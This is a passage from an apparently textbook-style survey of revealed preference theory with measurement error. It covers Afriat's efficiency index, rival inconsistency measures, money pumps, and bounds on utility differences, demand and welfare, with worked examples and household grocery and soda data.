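Their data are the supermarket records in which every household failed the exact quasilinear test. The records come from four grocery stores and cover the food purchases of 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993, divided into 26 four-week periods. The average household's $\varepsilon^*$ was \$31.96 per period, compared with average spending of \$213.75. Values ranged from \$5.73 for the most consistent household to \$156.42 for the least consistent.

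Each household's worst cycle sets its allowance $\varepsilon^*$, so this does not mean that households waste 15 percent of their food budgets. By the limits above, the average household's total money pump is between \$64 and \$831 over the two years, or 1 to 15 percent of what it spent.

The average purchases of all 494 households, by contrast, passed the test exactly. To allow for the chance that a different sample would have failed, Allen and Rehbeck resampled the households 5,000 times and obtained a 95 percent confidence interval for the average consumer's $\varepsilon^*$ of \$0 to \$3.17. Even the upper end is below the figure for the most consistent household. The errors shrank quickly as groups grew. For randomly drawn groups, the average $\varepsilon^*$ was about \$7 with 10 households, \$3 with 25 and \$0.20 with 494.

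Allen and Rehbeck prove that averaging does not make all behaviour look consistent. If quantities vary continuously and are unrelated to prices, each of the $T!$ ways of matching the average bundles with the price vectors is equally likely to be the cheapest. The chance that the actual matching is the cheapest, and that the data therefore pass, is $1/T!$ for any number of consumers. With 26 periods, this is about one in $4 \times 10^{26}$. When they assigned purchases to periods at random, none of their 1,000 simulated data sets passed.

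The size of the error is weaker evidence than the exact pass. In the simulations with random purchases, the average consumer's $\varepsilon^*$ was still only about \$2, well inside the confidence interval. The average of many random purchases barely changes from one period to the next, so a trader has little to exploit. An exact pass also doesn't prove that most households respond to prices. About 40 percent of the simulated groups still passed when each household had a 50 percent chance of buying at random, but fewer than 1 percent passed when that chance was 80 percent.

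The data that Allen and Rehbeck attribute to satisficing households also fit other explanations. Households whose tastes vary from month to month can optimise perfectly and still fail the test individually. If the distribution of tastes across households is the same in every period, these variations cancel in the average just as mistakes would. The model also assumes that a household consumes whatever it buys in the same period, so a family that stocks up on coffee during a sale and buys none the next month can look inconsistent even though it is spending carefully. A utility function fitted to average purchases may predict the market well under any of these explanations, but it cannot show how much the households lost, because averaging cancels the errors needed to measure the loss.

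## Measuring error as a share of the budget, and choosing among measures

The minimal error $\varepsilon^*$ and the total money pump are amounts of money, which makes sense only because the quasilinear model measures utility in money. In the budget model utility is ordinal, so an observer needs another unit for mistakes. In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring them as a share of what the agent spent. His cost-efficiency index is now the standard measure in empirical work, and Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, counted at least 70 empirical papers that use it. Other economists define error differently, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion about how badly an agent chose and even about which bundles it prefers.

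### Shrinking the budgets

Under GARP, each purchase counts as evidence against every bundle that cost no more. Afriat's idea was to count it as evidence only against bundles that were clearly cheaper. Choose a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and call $x^t$ revealed preferred to $x^s$ at efficiency $e$ if

$$p^t \cdot x^s \ \le\ e\, p^t \cdot x^t,$$

and strictly so if the inequality is strict. With $e = 0.9$, for instance, a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that were at least 10 percent cheaper. Lowering $e$ removes revealed preferences and so breaks cycles. The cost-efficiency index is the largest $e$ at which the remaining preferences satisfy GARP. (Strictly, it is the supremum, because GARP can hold just below the index and fail at the index itself.)

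In data set A, each purchase cost 5 and the other bundle would have cost 4. Both revealed preferences are strict if $e$ is above 0.8. At 0.8 they become ties, which GARP allows, so the index is 0.8. In the version with prices one cent apart, the costs are 3.02 and 3.01, so the index is 0.997.

With more observations, we need to break only one link in each cycle that contains a strict preference. The easiest link to break is the one where the agent passed up the smallest saving, as a share of its spending. The index therefore falls short of 1 by the smallest proportional saving in the worst cycle, whereas $\varepsilon^*$ is the average saving in the worst cycle. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, point out that the index must equal one of the cost ratios $p^t \cdot x^s / p^t \cdot x^t$. There are at most $T^2$ of these, so a computer can find the index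 exactly, although most empirical papers approximate it by repeatedly halving an interval.

Afriat's theorem survives the change. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, prove that GARP at efficiency $e$ holds exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive multipliers $\lambda_t$ with

$$u_s \ \le\ u_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - e\,x^t)$$

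for all $s$ and $t$. The utility function is then

$$u(x) = \min_t \{\, u_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x - e\,x^t) \,\}.$$

By the same argument as for Afriat's original formula, each purchase is at least as good as anything in the shrunken budget. For data set A with $e = 0.8$, setting both utility numbers to 4 and both multipliers to 1 gives $\min\{x_1 + 2x_2,\ 2x_1 + x_2\}$, which also minimised the common allowance in the quasilinear model.

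The index is harder to define for a quasilinear agent. Castillo and Freer note that money is then one of the goods, so an observer could shrink either the whole budget or only the part measured in money, and the two methods give different values.

### The index and indirect utility

As before, we can divide each price vector by the agent's spending, so that the budget is 1. The shrunken budget contains the bundles with $p^t \cdot x \le e$, or equivalently $(p^t/e) \cdot x \le 1$. Cutting the budget by a fifth therefore has the same effect as raising every price by a quarter. The best utility in the shrunken budget is $v(p^t/e)$, so $u$ rationalises the data at efficiency $e$ exactly when

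$$v(p^t/e) \ \le\ u(x^t) \ \le\ v(p^t)$$

in every observation. The second inequality always holds, because the agent could afford what it bought. When $e = 1$, the two bounds coincide and the purchase is optimal.

In the quasilinear model, the allowance $\varepsilon$ is subtracted from utility, so it needs a unit, whereas $e$ only rescales prices. Cubing $u$ also cubes $v$ and leaves $e$ unchanged, as an ordinal model requires.

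In data set A, under the utility function above, the agent could have reached a utility of 5 at the first price vector, (0.2, 0.4). At prices a quarter higher, (0.25, 0.5), it could have reached 4, which is the utility of the bundle it bought.

### Overspending for the utility reached

The same number also measures overspending. Polisson and Quah say a utility function cost-rationalises the data at efficiency $e$ if, in every observation $t$, any bundle at least as good as the chosen bundle $x^t$ would have cost at least $e$ times what the agent spent. At $e = 1$, every purchase was the cheapest way to reach its utility level.

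For the usual utility functions, which are continuous and locally non-satiated, this is equivalent to rationalising the data at efficiency $e$. If some bundle $y$ was as good as $x^t$ but cost less than the share $e$ of the budget, then by local non-satiation a bundle close to $y$ was better than $x^t$ and still cost less than that share, so $x^t$ was not the best choice in the shrunken budget. Conversely, if some $y$ in the shrunken budget was better than $x^t$, then by continuity the agent could have bought slightly less than $y$, at a cost strictly below the share $e$, and still have been better off than with $x^t$.

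Polisson and Quah regard rationalising and cost-rationalising as equally natural. For shopping data, where the observer sees only some of what a household buys, they argue that requiring both is reasonable. A household that economises on groceries has more money for everything else. In a laboratory, overspending means the experimenter could have given the subject a smaller budget without making the subject worse off.

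Many papers overinterpret the index by reading a score of 0.8 as an agent "wasting" 20 percent of its income. Echenique objects that waste presupposes a level of welfare the agent could have reached for less money, and that no utility function fits choices that score below 1. For example, an agent might spend 1 each time, buying (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The second bundle would have cost 0.5 in the first observation, and the first would have cost 0.8 in the second. The index is 0.8, because ignoring savings of up to 20 percent is enough to break the cycle. But swapping the two bundles would have cut the agent's total spending from 2 to 1.3, a saving of 35 percent.

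Polisson and Quah's wording avoids the problem, and Echenique recommends it. An index of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the agent overspent by at most 20 percent in every observation, give or take an arbitrarily small amount. Under any other well-behaved utility function, the agent overspent by at least about 20 percent in at least one observation. The index doesn't determine how much the agent overspent in the other observations, so it can't be used to calculate total overspending.

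The index also misses savings from buying the same bundles on different dates. Polisson and Quah give the example of an agent that buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). It spent 10 and could have bought the same bundles in the opposite order for 8, so its total money pump is 2. But it satisfies GARP, so its index is 1, a perfect score. They defend this score by saying that the second observation might be a festive season, when a household wants more food despite the higher prices. The disagreement is about the model, since the quasilinear model rules out this explanation by keeping the agent's tastes and value of money the same on both dates.

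### A perfect score for inconsistent choices

An agent can also score 1 while violating GARP. In data set D, for example, it buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 0) at prices (2, 1).

| Prices | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | **2** | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | **4** |

In the first observation, the bundles cost the same, so (1, 1) is revealed preferred to (2, 0). In the second, (1, 1) was cheaper, so (2, 0) is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 1). This cycle violates GARP. But for any efficiency $e$ below 1, the first preference disappears, because (2, 0) cost more than the shrunken budget. GARP therefore holds for every such $e$, so the index is 1.

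A score of 1 means only that the agent's mistakes might have been arbitrarily small, so checking whether the data satisfy GARP requires a separate test.

### Other ways to count errors

Afriat's index applies the same $e$ to every observation. Varian proposed giving each observation its own efficiency $e_t$ and keeping the total adjustment as small as possible, for instance by minimising the sum of the squared shortfalls $1 - e_t$. In data set A, reducing one of the two efficiencies to 0.8 is enough to make the choices consistent, so one purchase can be optimal and the other a mistake that wastes 20 percent of the budget.

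The Houtman–Maks index, from 1985, is the share of observations in the largest subset that satisfies GARP. Halevy and colleagues show that the Afriat and Houtman–Maks indices are both restricted versions of Varian's. Afriat's index requires all the efficiencies to be equal, and the Houtman–Maks index requires each to be either 0 or 1.

An example from Echenique shows why the distinction matters. Alice and Bob each shop ten times, with a budget of 1 and prices that alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Each has two sets of tastes, one that leads them to spend 90 percent of the budget on good 2 and one that leads them to spend 90 percent on good 1. Alice follows the first set nine times and the second on her last trip, while Bob alternates. Both have an index of 0.8, because one lapse creates the same cycle as five. Dropping one observation makes Alice consistent, but Bob needs five dropped.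 Varian's approach also separates them. If we add up the shortfalls without squaring them, Alice's total is 0.4 and Bob's is 1.

The index ranks another pair of agents in the wrong order. Each agent chooses among four goods and again switches between two sets of tastes. Under the first, it buys only goods 1 and 2, spending shares $\frac{1}{2} + \theta$ and $\frac{1}{2} - \theta$ of its budget on them. Under the second, it divides its budget in the same way between goods 3 and 4. The two goods it buys cost 2 and 3 on that occasion, and the other two cost 1 each. The index is then $\frac{5}{12} + \frac{\theta}{6}$. Increasing $\theta$ from 0 to 0.4 raises the index from 0.42 to 0.48, but it also increases the instability of tastes, measured by the distance between the two vectors of budget shares, from 1 to 1.28. The agent with less stable tastes therefore looks more rational. Echenique admits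 that this measure of instability is arbitrary, but the example is a good reason not to rank people by small differences in the index.

**Dropping observations.** The drawback of the Houtman–Maks index is that it makes no distinction between a one-cent mistake and a mistake that costs half the budget. It is also hard to compute. Finding the largest consistent subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* speeds up the search by simplifying Afriat's inequalities. GARP depends only on whether each cost difference $p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ is positive, negative or zero. For $n$ observations, we can therefore replace every positive difference by $n/(n+1)$ and every negative one by $-1/(n+1)$, and then set all the multipliers to 1. A cycle contains at most $n$ links, so if even one of them is positive, the total is at least

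$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n-1}{n+1} \ =\ \frac{1}{n+1} \ >\ 0.$$

The only cycles with a negative total are then the ones that violate GARP. A yes-or-no variable for each observation records whether to keep it, which gives an integer programme with $2n$ variables, where the best earlier version needed about $n^2$. In simulations with 1,000 slightly erratic choices, the new programme solved all 40 cases, taking about three minutes on average for the hardest group. The earlier version did not finish any of them within an hour. With purely random choices over five goods and 500 or more observations, neither version finished within an hour.

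**Money pumps.** Echenique, Lee and Shum's measure (2011) is the money a trader could extract from an agent by exploiting cycles that violate GARP. In data set D it is 1, all from the second observation, so the measure detects the violation that Afriat's index misses. In data set A it is 2, the same as the total money pump.

**First-order conditions.** A consumer who optimises and buys some of every good is willing to trade goods at the rate given by their prices. de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, measure how far the agent's own rate of exchange, the ratio of its marginal utilities, is from the ratio of prices. With two goods, they look for the smallest $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 for which some utility function satisfies

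$$1 - \varepsilon \ \le\ \frac{\text{ratio of marginal utilities}}{\text{ratio of prices}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

in every observation. This $\varepsilon$ is a pure number, unlike the $\varepsilon$ of the quasilinear model. It also measures how badly the agent would have to misread prices for its choices to be optimal. In data set A the price of good 1 relative to good 2 was 1/2 and then 2. If the agent believed that it was 1 both times, utility $x_1 + x_2$ would make both purchases optimal. The agent's beliefs would then have been off by a factor of 2, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and no utility function does better.

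Yet $x_1 + x_2$ is a poor choice if we care about overspending. At prices (1, 2), the agent spent 5 on the bundle (1, 2), but under this function three units of good 1 would have given the same utility and cost only 3, so the efficiency is only 0.6. The function that minimises the error in relative prices therefore differs from the one that minimises overspending.

de Clippel and Rozen prove that their measure is never smaller than the shortfall of Afriat's index from 1. Small errors in relative prices thus guarantee small overspending, but the converse fails. They applied both measures to an experiment in which 1,182 adults each chose from 25 budgets. For 15 percent of pairs of subjects, the measures disagreed about who was more rational.

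One attraction of first-order conditions is that they extend to theories that restrict slopes. Suppose the two goods are payments in two states of the world, and change the second purchase in data set A from (2, 1) to (4, 2). The data now satisfy GARP, and Afriat's index is 1, but no risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility would choose this way. Such an agent buys a larger payment in state 2 than in state 1 only if the ratio of state 1's price to state 2's is at least the ratio of their probabilities. The first purchase therefore requires state 1 to be at most half as likely as state 2, and the second requires it to be at least twice as likely.

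Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue for perturbing prices, beliefs or marginal utilities rather than shrinking budgets, because the problem is the slope of the budget line and not its position. Their measure is a rescaled version of de Clippel and Rozen's for risk-averse expected utility. In three experiments with over 1,000 subjects each, people whose Afriat index was close to 1 varied widely in how close they came to expected utility. We therefore learn little about any particular theory of choice under risk from an index of 1 for utility functions in general. Polisson and Quah point out that we can also compute Afriat's index for a narrower class, such as expected utility, by finding how far budgets must shrink before a function in that class fits.

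**Utility thresholds.** Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, stays closest to the idea of an agent that settles for a good enough option. The agent may choose $x$ when $y$ is available as long as

$$u(x) + \delta(y) \ \ge\ u(y),$$

where $\delta(y)$ is a positive threshold that can differ from one option to another. The agent never chooses an option when an obviously better one is available, such as a bundle with more of every good.

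Suppose that the agent bought $x$ when $y$ cost strictly less. It could have afforded a bundle $z$ with more of everything than $y$. Because it bought $x$ instead, $u(x) \ge u(z) - \delta(z)$. Because it would never choose $y$ over $z$, $u(y) < u(z) - \delta(z)$. So $u(x)$ exceeds $u(y)$, even though the agent doesn't maximise utility exactly. Strict revealed preferences therefore can't form a cycle, and Dziewulski proves that if there are no such cycles, the model fits. If $y$ cost exactly as much as $x$, we learn only that $u(y)$ exceeds $u(x)$ by at most $\delta(y)$.

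Data set D passes this test because one of its two revealed preferences is a tie. Data set A fails, and so does the version with prices a cent apart. To allow for larger mistakes, we have to assume that fewer improvements are obvious. If the agent is sure to notice an improvement only when it raises every quantity by more than a factor of $1/e$, then a purchase reveals a strict preference only over bundles that cost less than $e$ times what the agent spent. The model then fits the data if and only if $e$ is no higher than Afriat's index. On this interpretation, the agent in data set A overlooks improvements of up to 25 percent.

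The table compares the measures on three data sets.

| Measure | Unit of error | Data set A | Data set A, prices a cent apart | Data set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | Cut in every budget | 20% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Varian | Sum of separate cuts | 20% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Houtman and Maks | Observations dropped | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Echenique, Lee and Shum | Money extracted | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| de Clippel and Rozen | Error in relative prices | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
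| Dziewulski | Cycle of strict preferences | Fails | Fails | Fits |

### Why no measure has every desirable property

Chen and colleagues prove that no measure of error can be both accurate and continuous, though both requirements seem modest. An accurate measure is zero exactly when some continuous and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the data. A continuous measure never jumps in response to a tiny change in prices or purchases.

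Data set D shows why. Suppose the second purchase were $(2 - \delta,\ 2\delta)$ instead of (2, 0), for some small positive $\delta$. It would still cost 4 at prices (2, 1), but at prices (1, 1) it would cost $2 + \delta$, which the agent could not afford in the first observation. This removes the cycle, so GARP holds and an accurate measure must give an error of zero. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the data approach data set D, so an accurate measure that is also continuous must give D an error of zero, even though D violates GARP.

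Afriat's and Varian's measures are continuous and so fail to detect such cases. The Houtman–Maks index and the money pump are accurate but discontinuous. In data set D, for example, the money pump falls from 1 to 0 as soon as $\delta$ is positive. Chen and colleagues show that the continuous measures' inaccuracy is limited, because whenever the measured error is zero, an arbitrarily small change in purchases would restore GARP. Still, if many agents in a study are close to the boundary between satisfying and violating GARP, the results may depend on which kind of measure the researcher uses, and Chen and colleagues see no principled way to choose.

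For recovering preferences, a second result is more troubling. We would like to choose the utility function with the smallest error, but usually there isn't one. In data set D, take a small positive $\eta$ and let

$$u(x) = \min\left\{\, 2x_1 + x_2 - 3,\ \ 1 + \frac{x_1 + x_2 - 2}{2\eta} \,\right\}.$$

Then (1, 1) has utility 0 and (2, 0) has utility 1. The second purchase was optimal, but in the first the agent overspent by a share $\eta$ of the budget, because $2 - 2\eta$ units of good 1 would also have given utility 0. We can make $\eta$ as small as we like, but the second term then becomes steeper without limit, and at $\eta = 0$ the formula is undefined. No other well-behaved function reaches zero error either. If (1, 1) is at least as good as (2, 0), the agent overspent by at least a quarter of the budget in the second observation. If (2, 0) is better, then slightly less than two units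 of good 1 is also better than (1, 1), so the agent overspent in the first.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under Varian's measure, this happens for every data set that violates GARP. The same is true of least squares, which measures how far the purchases are from the nearest consistent ones, and of the swaps index, which measures how many affordable bundles were better than the chosen one. For Afriat's index it happens for all but a rare set of violations. Data set A is one of the exceptions, because the proportional savings in its two observations are equal. The Houtman–Maks index always has a best-fitting function, because we can drop the fewest possible observations and rationalise the rest exactly.

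The difficulty comes from the class of utility functions rather than from the measures. Chen and colleagues show that a continuous and accurate measure with a best-fitting function exists exactly when the data sets that the class can rationalise form a closed set, meaning that any limit of such data sets can also be rationalised. GARP fails this condition because it treats ties differently from strict preferences. Risk-averse expected utility satisfies it, as does homothetic utility, where multiplying two bundles by the same factor never changes their ranking. The quasilinear model also satisfies it, because cyclical monotonicity uses only weak inequalities. This gives $\varepsilon^*$ an advantage, since it is continuous, is zero exactly when the data fit, and always comes with a utility function that attains it.

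### Preferences shared by all good fits

Even when no utility function fits best, those that fit nearly as well as possible may agree on how to rank some bundles. Chen and colleagues call a bundle $y$ robustly preferred to $z$ if there is some level of fit such that every utility function fitting at least that well gives $y$ at least as much utility as $z$. When best-fitting functions exist, this means that all of them give $y$ at least as much utility as $z$.

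For Afriat's index, we can find these preferences without searching through utility functions. We first compute the index $e^*$. If GARP holds at efficiency $e^*$, we keep all the revealed preferences at that efficiency; otherwise, we keep only the strict ones. We then add the rule that more is better and chain the preferences together.

In data set D, this leaves only the strict preference for (2, 0) over (1, 1). In Echenique's two-purchase example, where the index is 0.8, it leaves only a preference for (0.4, 0.8) over (1, 0). The agent gave up a saving of 50 percent to buy (0.4, 0.8) and 20 percent to buy (1, 0), so the bundle bought at the larger sacrifice ranks higher. In data set A the sacrifices were equal, and the agent is indifferent.

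The answer can depend on the measure, so choosing a measure partly means deciding which choices to trust. In data set D, the Houtman–Maks index and least squares both leave the two bundles unranked.

In real data, the differences between measures may be smaller. Chen and colleagues studied 267 American households that regularly bought soda, only 16 of which satisfied GARP. They asked how much more of other drinks a household would need to make up for a 25 percent cut in soda. With Varian's measure, the median lower bound was 10 percent more and the median upper bound was 63 percent more. Afriat's index and the Houtman–Maks index gave similar overall patterns, but Varian's bounds were narrower than Afriat's for 92 percent of households. Even Varian's bounds are wide, so we can infer from the data that households need some compensation, but not very precisely how much.

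### Fitting a formula

Many researchers avoid these problems by restricting utility to a formula with a few parameters. Best-fitting parameter values usually exist, and the parameters have a direct meaning, such as the agent's aversion to risk.

To separate the misfit due to the formula from the agent's own inconsistency, Halevy and colleagues calculate the efficiency of each purchase under a given utility function and combine the shortfalls into a single loss, following a suggestion of Varian's. They prove that the smallest loss over all well-behaved utility functions, or more precisely the infimum, equals the corresponding inconsistency index. Restricting the search to a family can only increase the loss, so

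$$\text{smallest loss in the family} \ =\ \text{inconsistency} + \text{misspecification}.$$

The inconsistency is the same for every family, which means that an observer can compare formulas by their total loss.

If loss is the worst shortfall in efficiency, as in Afriat's index, the inconsistency in data set A is 0.2. Among formulas of the form $ax_1 + bx_2$, the best choice is $a = b$, which gives an efficiency of 0.6 in both observations and a loss of 0.4, of which 0.2 is misspecification. With the formula $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$, the agent could have reached the utility of each purchase by spending 4 instead of 5. The loss is then 0.2, all of it from inconsistency in the choices, so this formula adds no misspecification.

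The usual alternative is to choose parameters by least squares, minimizing the distance between the predicted and observed bundles. Halevy and colleagues object that this ignores most of the information in a choice, which reveals that the agent prefers the chosen bundle to everything else it could afford, not only to the predicted bundle. Distance can also be a poor guide to the size of a mistake. An agent with utility $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, a budget of 1 and prices (1, 1.01) should spend everything on good 1. If it spends everything on good 2 instead, it wastes only about one percent of its budget, but its purchase is as far from the prediction as the budget allows.

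To compare the methods, Halevy and colleagues ran an experiment with 203 subjects. Each subject first divided budgets between assets that paid off in different states. The software immediately used both methods to fit the same kind of utility function, which could give the worse outcome more or less weight than its probability. It then offered the subject pairs of portfolios that the two fitted functions ranked differently.

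The efficiency-based method had a small advantage, predicting about 54 percent of these choices. Least squares predicted the other 46 percent, because the pairs included only cases where the methods disagreed. For some subjects, one method predicted more than two thirds of the choices, and for almost 60 percent of those subjects it was the efficiency-based method. The advantage was larger among subjects whose fitted preferences favoured extremes over mixtures, as in the example above. The efficiency-based method predicted 62.5 percent of their choices.

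Halevy and colleagues also used the loss to ask whether the extra weight on the worse outcome was necessary. In both this experiment and an earlier one, plain expected utility approximated the more general model well for about 40 percent of subjects. For these subjects, expected utility adds little misspecification, and most of its misfit would remain under the general model.

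## Bounding what the data leave undetermined

A formula with a few parameters gives the observer a single utility function, but often only because the formula excludes others that fit just as well. The observer can instead keep every utility function that fits and report what they all have in common. Chen and colleagues did this for rankings of bundles. In the quasilinear model, where utility is in units of money, we can also bound how much more one bundle is worth than another, how much the agent would buy at a new price, and how much a price change would help or hurt the agent.

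### Two wedges

Allen and Rehbeck separate two ways in which an agent's mistakes limit what an observer can learn. The first, the measurement wedge, arises because the agent's past choices were not exactly optimal, so more utility functions are compatible with them. The second, the prediction wedge, arises because the agent's future choices won't be exactly optimal either, so even an observer who knew the utility function couldn't tell which of the good-enough bundles the agent would pick.

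The measurement wedge and the prediction wedge are both measured in money. The exact theory sets both to zero, while Allen and Rehbeck set both equal to the minimal error $\varepsilon^*$. No utility function would fit the past choices if the measurement wedge were smaller. Giving the prediction wedge the same size assumes that the model will be no further off in new situations than it was in the data.

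The observer adds a hypothetical purchase $\tilde x$ at new prices $\tilde p$ to the data set and recomputes the minimal error. If the error is still $\varepsilon^*$, the purchase is a possible prediction.

### How much more one bundle is worth

The inequality behind the minimal error already limits differences in utility. If the agent bought $x^r$ at prices $p^r$ and came within $\varepsilon$ of the best choice, then $u(x^s) - u(x^r)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the extra cost of $x^s$ at those prices. This extra cost is negative if $x^s$ was cheaper.

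We can also go from $x^r$ to $x^s$ through other bundles that the agent bought, adding up the limits on the links. Each link adds $\varepsilon$, but the total may still be lower than the direct limit. The best upper bound is the lowest total over all such chains. We find it with the shortest-route calculation from the exact test, adding $\varepsilon$ to the length of each link. Swapping the two bundles and changing the sign gives the lower bound.

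In data set C, the agent bought 1 unit at a price of 3, then 3 units at 2, then 2 units at 1, and its minimal error is 0.5. The table shows the most that utility can rise over a single link when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Starting from | To 1 unit | To 2 units | To 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, bought at 3 | | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 units, bought at 1 | −0.5 | | 1.5 |
| 3 units, bought at 2 | −3.5 | −1.5 | |

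Going from 2 units to 3 raises utility by at most 1.5, and going back lowers it by at least 1.5, so $u(3) - u(2) = 1.5$. For $u(3) - u(1)$, the direct upper limit is 6.5, but the chain through 2 units reduces it to $3.5 + 1.5 = 5$. The lower limit is 3.5. For $u(2) - u(1)$, the upper limit is 3.5, and the chain from 2 units to 3 and then to 1 gives a lower limit of 2. Every value between the limits is possible, because the average of two utility functions that $\varepsilon$-rationalise the data also does so.

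The one difference we know exactly is between the two bundles on which the agent contradicted itself. This happens in every data set with a positive minimal error, because at $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^*$ there is no slack left around the worst cycle and all its inequalities hold with equality. The precision comes from choosing the smallest possible $\varepsilon$. If we allow an error of 0.6 instead, the third unit could be worth anything from 1.4 to 1.6.

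### Predicting demand at a new price

The approximate law of demand, which we derived earlier from the slopes of $V$, keeps the average saving on any cycle of two observations at or below $\varepsilon$. It must also hold between each observation and a hypothetical purchase. With one good and a new price above $p^r$, it becomes

$$\tilde x \ \le\ x^r + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\tilde p - p^r}.$$

Suppose the price in data set C becomes 2.5. Because the agent bought 2 units at a price of 1, it can now buy at most $2 + 1/1.5 = 8/3$ units. The purchase of 3 units at a price of 2 gives a looser limit of 5 units, and the purchase of 1 unit at a price of 3 has no effect. Longer cycles add no further limits, so the agent will buy between 0 and 8/3 units.

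We can find how much each wedge contributes by removing the other. If the agent were sure to optimise exactly at the new price, only the measurement wedge would remain, and the range would be 0 to 2. The upper end follows from two inequalities. The purchase of 3 units at a price of 2 implies $u(\tilde x) \le u(3) + 2(\tilde x - 3) + 0.5$, whose right side equals $u(2) + 2\tilde x - 4$. An exact optimum must also satisfy $u(\tilde x) - 2.5\tilde x \ge u(2) - 5$, and together these give $\tilde x \le 2$. If instead the observer knew the utility function to be $\min\{3x,\ 2x + 1.5,\ x + 4\}$, one of those that fit, the best purchase would be 1.5 units, but an agent that might lose up to 0.5 could buy anything from 0.5 to 2.5.

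Longer cycles tighten the bound at some prices. At a price of 3.5, comparing the new purchase with one observation at a time limits it to 2.4 units, but a cycle through both the 2-unit and the 3-unit purchases lowers the limit to 7/3 units, or about 2.33.

Allen and Rehbeck prove that, with one good, neither the upper nor the lower bound ever rises with the price, even if the agent's observed purchases did. The upper bound is finite only if the new price is above the lowest observed price. With several goods, some weighted average of the observed price vectors must have a lower price for every good than the new price vector does. Otherwise, the data do not rule out arbitrarily large purchases.

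The budget model gives much weaker predictions. Even if the agent optimises perfectly, new prices alone don't limit how much of any single good it buys, because it might have any amount to spend. To bound purchases, the observer also has to assume something about spending. The quasilinear model doesn't require such an assumption. Adding one can make the bounds much narrower when there are several goods, but it may also contradict the rest of the data.

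### Gains and losses from price changes

To judge a tax or subsidy, we want to know how a price change affects the agent's net utility. The approximate slopes of $V$ bound this effect. If prices rise from $p^t$ to $p$, the agent can still buy $x^t$ at an extra cost of $x^t \cdot (p - p^t)$, so the best attainable net utility falls by at most that cost plus $\varepsilon$. We can chain these bounds as before, with prices and bundles swapping roles.

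The prediction wedge also matters here, because the agent may not reach $V(p)$. The bundle $x$ it picks gives it $u(x) - p \cdot x$, which Allen and Rehbeck call the approximate indirect utility. This can be up to $\varepsilon$ below $V(p)$. When we compare two prices, the agent may fall short at either one, so the range for the change in approximate indirect utility extends up to $\varepsilon$ further in each direction.

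In data set C, at a price of 2, the agent could have bought 2 units, so the best attainable net utility, $V(2)$, is at least $u(2) - 4$. The agent bought 3 units, which came within 0.5 of the best, so $V(2)$ is at most $u(3) - 6 + 0.5$. The third unit is worth 1.5, so this upper bound also equals $u(2) - 4$, and therefore $V(2) = u(2) - 4$. The same reasoning gives $V(1) = u(2) - 1.5$. A price cut from 2 to 1 therefore raises $V$ by exactly 2.5 and raises the net utility the agent attains by between 2 and 3.

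A price cut from 3 to 2 raises $V$ by between 0.5 and 2, and the agent's attained gain is between 0 and 2.5, so the cut can't hurt the agent but might not help it. A rise from 2 to 2.5, a price the agent never faced, lowers $V$ by between 0.25 and 1. The agent might still end up 0.25 better off if it chose badly before the rise and well after it.

Economists usually measure the gain from a price cut by the change in consumer surplus, which is the area under the demand curve between the two prices (with price on the horizontal axis). This equals the change in $V$, because demand is minus the slope of $V$. A finite data set contains only a few points on the demand curve, so each link in a chain contributes a rectangle whose area is a quantity times a price step. For one good and data that fit exactly, Allen and Rehbeck show that the largest possible gain from a price cut is the area under the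 upper bound on demand. If the agent in data set C had bought 1, 2 and 3 units at prices of 3, 2 and 1, its demand between prices 2 and 3 would be between 1 and 2 units, so a cut from 3 to 2 would be worth between 1 and 2.

When there are errors, the simplest chain formula gives the true bound only to within $\varepsilon$. A linear programme gives the exact bound and does not require first predicting what the agent would buy.

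### Bundles the agent never bought

We could limit the effect of a price of 2.5, which the agent never faced, but we can say less about bundles it never bought. In data set C, 2.5 units are worth at most 1 more than 2 units, but there is no lower limit on the difference. If we take any utility function that fits and reduce the utility of 2.5 units to minus a million, it still fits, because the agent never bought 2.5 units and each of its purchases is still within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Allen and Rehbeck prove that, in general, if one of two bundles is missing from the data, one of the bounds on their difference in utility is infinite, and if both are missing, both bounds are infinite.

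Indirect utility avoids this problem because it is always convex and never rises with prices, whatever the shape of $u$. At each observed price, the purchase determines $V$ to within $\varepsilon$, given the utility of the bundle. Between observed prices, convexity keeps $V$ from rising above the straight line joining its values at those prices, and raising prices further cannot increase it. $V$ can't fall too far either, because the agent could still buy one of its earlier bundles. The bounds on $V$ are therefore finite unless prices are too low.

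To get similar limits for unobserved bundles, we have to assume something about the shape of $u$. Suppose the third unit is worth 1. If more is never worse, 2.5 units are worth between 0 and 1 more than 2. If $u$ is also concave, the range is 0.5 to 1, because the first half of the third unit must be worth at least as much as the second half.

Lanier and colleagues keep only the concave, increasing utility functions that minimise total waste, and use linear programming to find the largest and smallest utility differences these functions allow between any two bundles. The programme gives each new bundle an unknown price vector at which it would be exactly optimal. A concave function always has such prices (or can come arbitrarily close), and the constraints remain linear because the bundles are known. Requiring zero error at the new bundles therefore imposes concavity without predicting that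 the agent will stop making mistakes.

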